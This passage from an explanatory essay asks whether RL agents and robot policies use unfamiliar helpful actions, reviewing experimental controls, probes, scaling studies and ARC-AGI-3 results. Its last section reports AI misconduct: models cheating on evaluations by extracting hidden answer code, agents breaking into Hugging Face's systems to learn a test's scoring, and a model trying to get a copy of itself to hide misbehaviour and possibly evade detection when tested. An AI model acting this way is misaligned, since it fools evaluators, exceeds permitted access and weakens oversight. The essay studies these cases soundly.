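| 2% | 80% | 5% | Inability in A |
| 2% | 3% | 3% | Indifference, if the agent knows what the lever does |
| 2% | 80% | 78% | The agent pursues the lever for itself |

In the first row, the practised agent pulls the lever when it helps and mostly leaves it alone otherwise. The original agent's 2% rate is therefore poor evidence that it was indifferent to a shorter route. It may have been unable to recognise the lever or predict the effect of pulling it.

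In the second row, practice makes almost no difference. The experimenter should put the copy back in a practice room to check whether it can still get out. If it can, it has kept the skill but doesn't use it when there is another way to the goal. The gain from using the lever also has to be large enough to matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lever in the original room raises the return by only 0.02, and training may never have taught the agent to respond to such small differences. If the long way took 60 steps instead of 17, the lever would raise the return by about 0.31. If the agent's rate still stayed at 3%, that would be much better evidence of indifference.

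The third row resembles the case of the surplus keys in Procgen. Before concluding that the agent pursues levers for their own sake, the experimenter should check that the agent's network can distinguish an open gate from a closed one. Moving the lever several steps off the route would also help, because an agent that makes a detour to pull it isn't just responding to a lever it happens to pass.

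A weakness of this design is that practice can change what an agent pursues as well as what it can do. The 80% in condition B shows that practice was enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the original agent already preferred shorter routes.

### Floors, probes and brief retraining

The rates need to be compared with those of a random agent. An agent that picks uniformly among five actions and spends three steps beside the lever pulls it at least once in 49% of episodes. A rate of 2% would be far below chance, which would suggest that training had made the agent rarely pull the lever or much more likely to walk on. If a random agent seldom got near the lever, 2% might be no different from chance.

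Concluding that two conditions don't differ also requires enough data. If the agent pulls in 3% of 100 episodes in both B and C, the true rates could plausibly differ by nearly five percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 episodes per condition, that figure falls to about 1.5 points. Keshari sets a margin and calls a policy equivalent to random play only if a statistical test rules out larger differences. The Heist policies did not meet this standard, so their scores were only "not distinguishable" from chance. Keshari also avoids treating repeated tests of one trained network as independent training runs. A claim about indifference likewise needs several agents trained from different starting weights.

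Researchers can test whether a network registers the lever by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to predict which squares the agent will step on and in which directions it will push the boxes. The study compares these probes with others that receive only the raw observation. Without this comparison, a probe's accuracy might come from its own computation rather than the network's.

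A probe for the lever would need the same comparison, and even if it succeeded, it would show only that the information is present in the network. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies probes to frozen robot policies that follow written instructions. In one case, the experimenters change the instruction from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, and the probe has to identify the new target from the policy's internal activity. As the paper's title suggests, a network can encode information that does not control the robot's actions.

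Changing the network's activity tests influence more directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies parts of a network that track the location of a piece of cheese, then replaces their activity with activity recorded in other mazes. When the replacement came from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the policy mostly headed for the top right, where the goal used to be. The network tracked the cheese, but the policy often still favored the old goal location. An equivalent test for the lever would record the network's activity when the agent is beside a lever, insert that activity when the agent is in a room without one, and check whether the probability of pulling rises.

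Brief fine-tuning can show how close the agent was to using the lever. The experimenter briefly trains a copy of the agent with levers and compares the number of steps it needs to start using them with the number needed by an agent that starts from random weights. Another copy trains for the same number of steps without levers, to check whether extra practice alone changes its behaviour. Rapid learning would suggest that the agent already had most of the necessary skills.

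### Controls in the main experiments

No published experiment on deep reinforcement-learning agents appears to combine all of these controls with the three conditions, but several include some of them. In the table, a dash marks a control missing from the main experiment.

| Experiment | Baseline | Check on what the network registers | Useful and useless cases | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
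| Moved coin in CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Agent with an invisible coin | Critic's estimates with and without a coin | – | New agents, with some coins moved |
| Surplus shields (Shah and colleagues) | Random agent | – | Monsters present or gone | New agents, with longer episodes |
| Lazy opponent in Pong (Delfosse and colleagues) | Random agent | Maps of influential pixels | Opponent's position helpful or misleading | New agents, with the lazy opponent |
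| Unfamiliar maze objects (Brown and Young) | Only a count of episodes that reached neither object | – | – | Second goal, before the test |
| Keys in new Heist mazes (Keshari) | Random agent | – | – | Longer training on the same levels |
| "Descend" in Craftax (Zabounidis and colleagues) | Probability at the start of training | Features in valid and invalid states | Action valid or invalid | Same agents continued training |

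The Craftax experiment has the most complete controls, which helped show that the agents neglected the stairs only at first. However, the action was available throughout training, so the experiment does not cover unfamiliar objects.

Most of the other experiments changed the training and trained new agents from scratch, so they do not show what the original network could already do. The CoinRun experiment examined the original network, but its clearest evidence concerns the critic, which does not choose the actions. Probing the policy's own layers, then briefly training the same network further with moved coins, would help show whether the agent had failed to detect the coin or had detected it without pursuing it.

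## Whether larger models and more varied training remove the failure

If an agent walks past a working lever because it cannot recognise the lever or predict its effect, a more capable successor may pull it. Developers mostly pursue capability by scaling up, but "scale" can mean at least four things, which remedy different faults:

- Variety of training tasks. The agent trains in rooms with many kinds of levers, doors and ropes. This can make a spurious cue unreliable, so that training stops favouring a policy that depends on it.
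- Network size. A larger network can represent finer distinctions, but it still can't tell what an unlabelled button does.
- Pretraining on other data. Before reinforcement learning begins, the network learns from text, images or recordings of other robots. It may then associate levers with opening gates, although pulling one never earned it a reward.
- Learning within an episode. The weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps a record of what it has tried and can act on that record, as Headless-AD did with its unlabelled actions.

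More of one kind of variety in training does not make up for a lack of another. CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels still did not learn to look for the coin when it was always at the end of the level. Commercial models often change in several ways at once between releases, such as size and training variety, so a higher score is not enough to identify which change produced it.

### XLand and AdA

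DeepMind's XLand project was an early attempt to train agents on a very wide range of tasks. XLand is a simulated 3D environment in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the goals, such as putting a purple sphere next to a yellow pyramid. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. With their weights frozen, these agents then played hand-written games kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. When an agent had no ready way to reach its goal, it often moved objects around until their arrangement matched the goal. Some agents also used an object as a ramp to reach a higher floor.

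DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to find out what objects do. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand with rules that could make two objects vanish or turn into a third when they touched. The agent often could not see these rules. In one test, it had to hold a black cube, but the room contained none. Bringing the right objects together created one, while a wrong combination destroyed objects the agent needed. The room reset after each trial but the agent's memory did not, so a mistake in one trial could help it in the next. Training tasks also ran over several trials and counted the reward from all of them, which made early exploration worthwhile.

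The AdA experiments varied three of the four kinds of scale. They compared networks with up to 265 million transformer parameters, pools of 200 million and 25 billion training tasks, and different numbers of trials. Scores on held-out tasks rose with each of these, and larger networks helped most when the agent had many trials. AdA had no pretraining on text or images from the internet, so an agent can learn to investigate new effects without it. However, the test tasks combined familiar shapes and colours under unfamiliar rules, so they provide little evidence about objects that look unlike anything in training.

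### Robot policies and unseen objects

Robots often encounter objects that look different from those in training and need a different grip. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Some add reinforcement learning afterwards.

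Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, varied the number of tasks used in this last stage, reinforcement learning. Every run started from the same pretrained model, π0.5, which had to grasp and lift household objects in simulation. The training sets ranged from one task to 144, with the largest pairing each of 12 objects with each of 12 scenes. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in about 30% of attempts on each set. They tested the trained models on six kinds of object that appeared in none of the training sets.

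They compared three ways of learning from the robot's own attempts:

- The model imitates its successful attempts.
- A critic learns to estimate the return of a proposed movement. The model's weights stay frozen, but it proposes 32 movements at a time and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate.
- The critic's estimates guide updates to the model itself, so that movements with high estimates become more likely.

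Training on a single task made the robot worse at handling unseen objects. As the number of tasks grew, both methods that used a critic overtook the original model, by up to 39 percentage points on unseen objects and up to 58 points on familiar objects in new scenes. Imitating successes improved performance substantially on only one unseen object, bowls.

The frozen model's weights did not change, so the movements that worked must already have been among those it could propose. If, for example, each proposal has a 5% chance of being a suitable movement, a set of 32 will include at least one 81% of the time. The original model therefore failed with new objects partly because it did not choose suitable movements that it was able to produce. An experimenter who saw only those failures would underestimate what the same weights could do with a better way of choosing.

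The kind of variety in the training data also mattered. Korniak and colleagues found that training on up to 16 scenes with the same object hardly raised success on unseen objects. When they instead added objects, with one scene for each, the robot improved on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. They suggest that a robot has to practise different ways of grasping before it can handle objects that need a new grip.

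Even then, the gains were largest for objects that resembled the training objects. The model with critic-guided updates improved substantially on forks and knives once training included spatulas, which need a similar grip, but it stopped improving after 64 tasks. Korniak and colleagues suggest none of the objects added later were similar enough to help. The frozen model improved on wine bottles and atomizers mainly when the largest training set added soap dispensers and salt shakers. Its success rate rose from 24% to 44% on wine bottles and from 29% to 42% on atomizers. With updated weights, success on atomizers rose from 42% to 58%, but on wine bottles it was only 12%, far below the original model. Reinforcement learning can therefore damage an ability the model already had while improving its performance on other new objects.

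These objects were new to the reinforcement-learning stage, but π0.5 may have seen them earlier, since forks and bottles are common and it had already trained on a vast collection of data. The robot also received an instruction to lift the object, so Korniak and colleagues' results do not show whether it would have used an unfamiliar object that nobody mentioned. LIBERO, another collection of simulated robot tasks, was much more varied, and training on more of its tasks affected only how much the robot forgot.

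*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the same model on the same range of objects. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of OpenVLA, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to imitate further demonstrations, and another with PPO. The training tasks used 16 objects and 16 tables. Increasing the number of demonstrations from about 16,000 to as many as 64,000 did not help. The two copies then did about equally well under training conditions, but the PPO copy did 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables.

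In one example with an unseen object, a robot trained by imitation kept trying to grasp an item it was already holding, while one trained with PPO lifted the item and finished the task. Liu and colleagues attribute the PPO robot's success to trial and error, which exposed it to a wider range of positions and let it practise recovering from its own mistakes. This is also a kind of variety, although it came from the robot's own attempts and not from additional tasks. PPO brought no comparable advantage when the experimenters changed only the visual surroundings. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of training requires considerably more resources than imitation.

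### More cubes for the same skill

A policy can also fail when it faces more objects than it has before, even if the objects are familiar. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) started with a simulated robot that had learned to move one cube to a target position. When a script chose the next cube, the robot used this skill to complete 97% of stacking episodes with one cube, 17% with two and none with three.

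Mattes and colleagues kept the skill's weights frozen and trained two other policies to work around it. One picks the next cube. The other reads a description of that cube's surroundings, which has the same size however many cubes there are, and adjusts the numbers that enter and leave the skill. If $z$ is one of these numbers, the adjusted value is

$$\tilde z = m z + o$$

The number stays the same when $m = 1$ and $o = 0$, and the second policy replaces it with $o$ when $m = 0$. The second policy can, for example, shift the target so that the robot carries a cube around a stack, or directly command the gripper to open. The skill itself still receives a scene with only one cube.

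After training with one to seven cubes, this combination completed at least 92% of stacking episodes with up to 20 cubes, and 48% with 30. Much of the decline came from the time limit. At 30 cubes, the robot placed a cube with a probability of about 0.75 per attempt but knocked an average of 0.64 others out of place, for a net gain of 0.11 cubes. If that rate held throughout an episode, the robot could need as many as $30/0.11 \approx 273$ attempts, but at about 2.3 seconds each, the 600-second limit allows only about 261. When Mattes and colleagues tripled the time limit, success with 30 cubes rose to 67%.

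This improvement did not require a larger skill network or pretraining on other data. The original skill could already move a cube, but it had no information about the other cubes and had never learned to release one onto a stack. A frozen policy that fails by itself may therefore succeed as part of a larger system. However, the main tests used identical cubes, and an object that the skill cannot move would need its own skill. Results were also weaker on a robot arm with a gripper, which completed 75% of stacking episodes with six cubes and 37% with ten.

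### Large robot models that repeat their demonstrations

Size and pretraining do not ensure that a robot responds to the object in front of it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which had learned LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time in the standard test, but its scenes were nearly the same as those in training. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed its movements.

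Beyond these individual demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues measured success rates, which fell most when they moved objects or changed the task. Recolouring or resizing objects generally had a smaller effect. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. Zhou and colleagues describe π0.5 as both larger and trained on more varied data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of data variety.

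*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar failure with instructions. When the experimenters asked for a different object in the same scene, the robot nearly always went for the original one. The models in both studies had learned by imitation, so these failures are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. They do resemble the CoinRun failure, because a robot can reach an object that is always in the same place without learning to look for it. π0.5 is also the model that Korniak and colleagues improved with reinforcement learning, so a robot's tendency to repeat its demonstrations need not be permanent.

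Pretraining may also provide information that a robot does not use. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) used probes to look for physical properties in seven robot models. From the models' processing of the objects' names, the probes identified the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time and the more expensive one about 80% of the time. Training on robot data made weight harder to read from this part of the network than in the original vision-language models.

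Xu then made objects heavier and indicated the change in the image or the instruction. In one test, a mug appeared full of coffee and weighed 186.1 grams instead of 16.5, and the robot dropped it. Most models lifted heavier objects in the same way as the originals, and their success rates fell. Three models changed their movements, but in response to the new wording or pixels rather than the weight. LIBERO's simulator computes an object's weight from its volume and ignores its contents, so training there had given the models little reason to use anything they had learned about coffee from text or images when lifting a mug.

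### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether current language models can discover what unfamiliar things do. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.50% among leading models. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. These models' large networks and extensive pretraining were evidently not enough for them to do well on the games.

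Help from human engineers did not solve the general problem either, because their strategies did not transfer. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 used a program that engineers had built for the purpose and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the benchmark's Standard harness. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The table gives Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning.

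| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing developers because it gives every model the same minimal support. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% from another harness with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes came from the Standard harness.

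Comparing harnesses is more useful than comparing models for understanding what a model can learn within an episode. Each row of the table compares the same model at the same reasoning setting, with different access to its earlier work. At high effort, better access raised the score by 45 percentage points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Some apparent failures to learn new rules therefore occurred because the model lost what it had already worked out.

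Astra also needed little trial and error. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It took notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it developed during the games.

The reasons for the improvement between models are less clear. Claude Opus 5's score on the benchmark also rose sharply in July, and The Decoder notes that its developer, Anthropic, had not explained why. More reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, as is data aimed at this kind of task. Scores have apparently continued to rise. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider's adapter, and that the winner of a separate competition, whose winning programs can run offline, scored 72.56%.

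These scores show that some language-model agents can work out unfamiliar objects and actions by trying them. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the complexity of the real world. A player also has to work out a game's mechanics to win, whereas the agent in the room with the lever can reach its goal without using the lever. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would learn to use something new when a familiar method already works.

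### Does more ability lead to more loophole use?

An agent may ignore the lever that adds a point without leading to the goal only because it has not discovered what the lever does. If so, a more capable version should start pulling it for the point.

Some evidence from language-model agents fits this prediction. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

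The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. In August, METR also reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

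These agents differ from the lever agent in ways that weaken the comparison. Their pretraining text describes many tools, software bugs and ways to cheat on a test, so a loophole that is new to the agent's current task may be familiar to the model. Reinforcement learning may also have rewarded similar behaviour. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passed a set of tests could have earned some of that reward through tricks that passed the tests without solving the problem. Using such a trick later would be closer to the CoinRun agent's habit of running right than to discovering a useful action that training had never rewarded. Without details of the training, outsiders cannot tell whether an agent is repeating a rewarded trick or has found a new one.

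METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on ability alone. METR did not run anything like the three-condition test for the lever.

Some evidence also suggests that more capable models do not always use loopholes more. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at unfamiliar games, did so in none. If this result is reliable, training can reduce loophole use even as a model's abilities grow.

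However, this was a single test by the model's own developer, and Astra might behave differently in another setting. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported cases of the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model could therefore score 0% because it recognises that it is being tested, rather than because it keeps to its permitted target.
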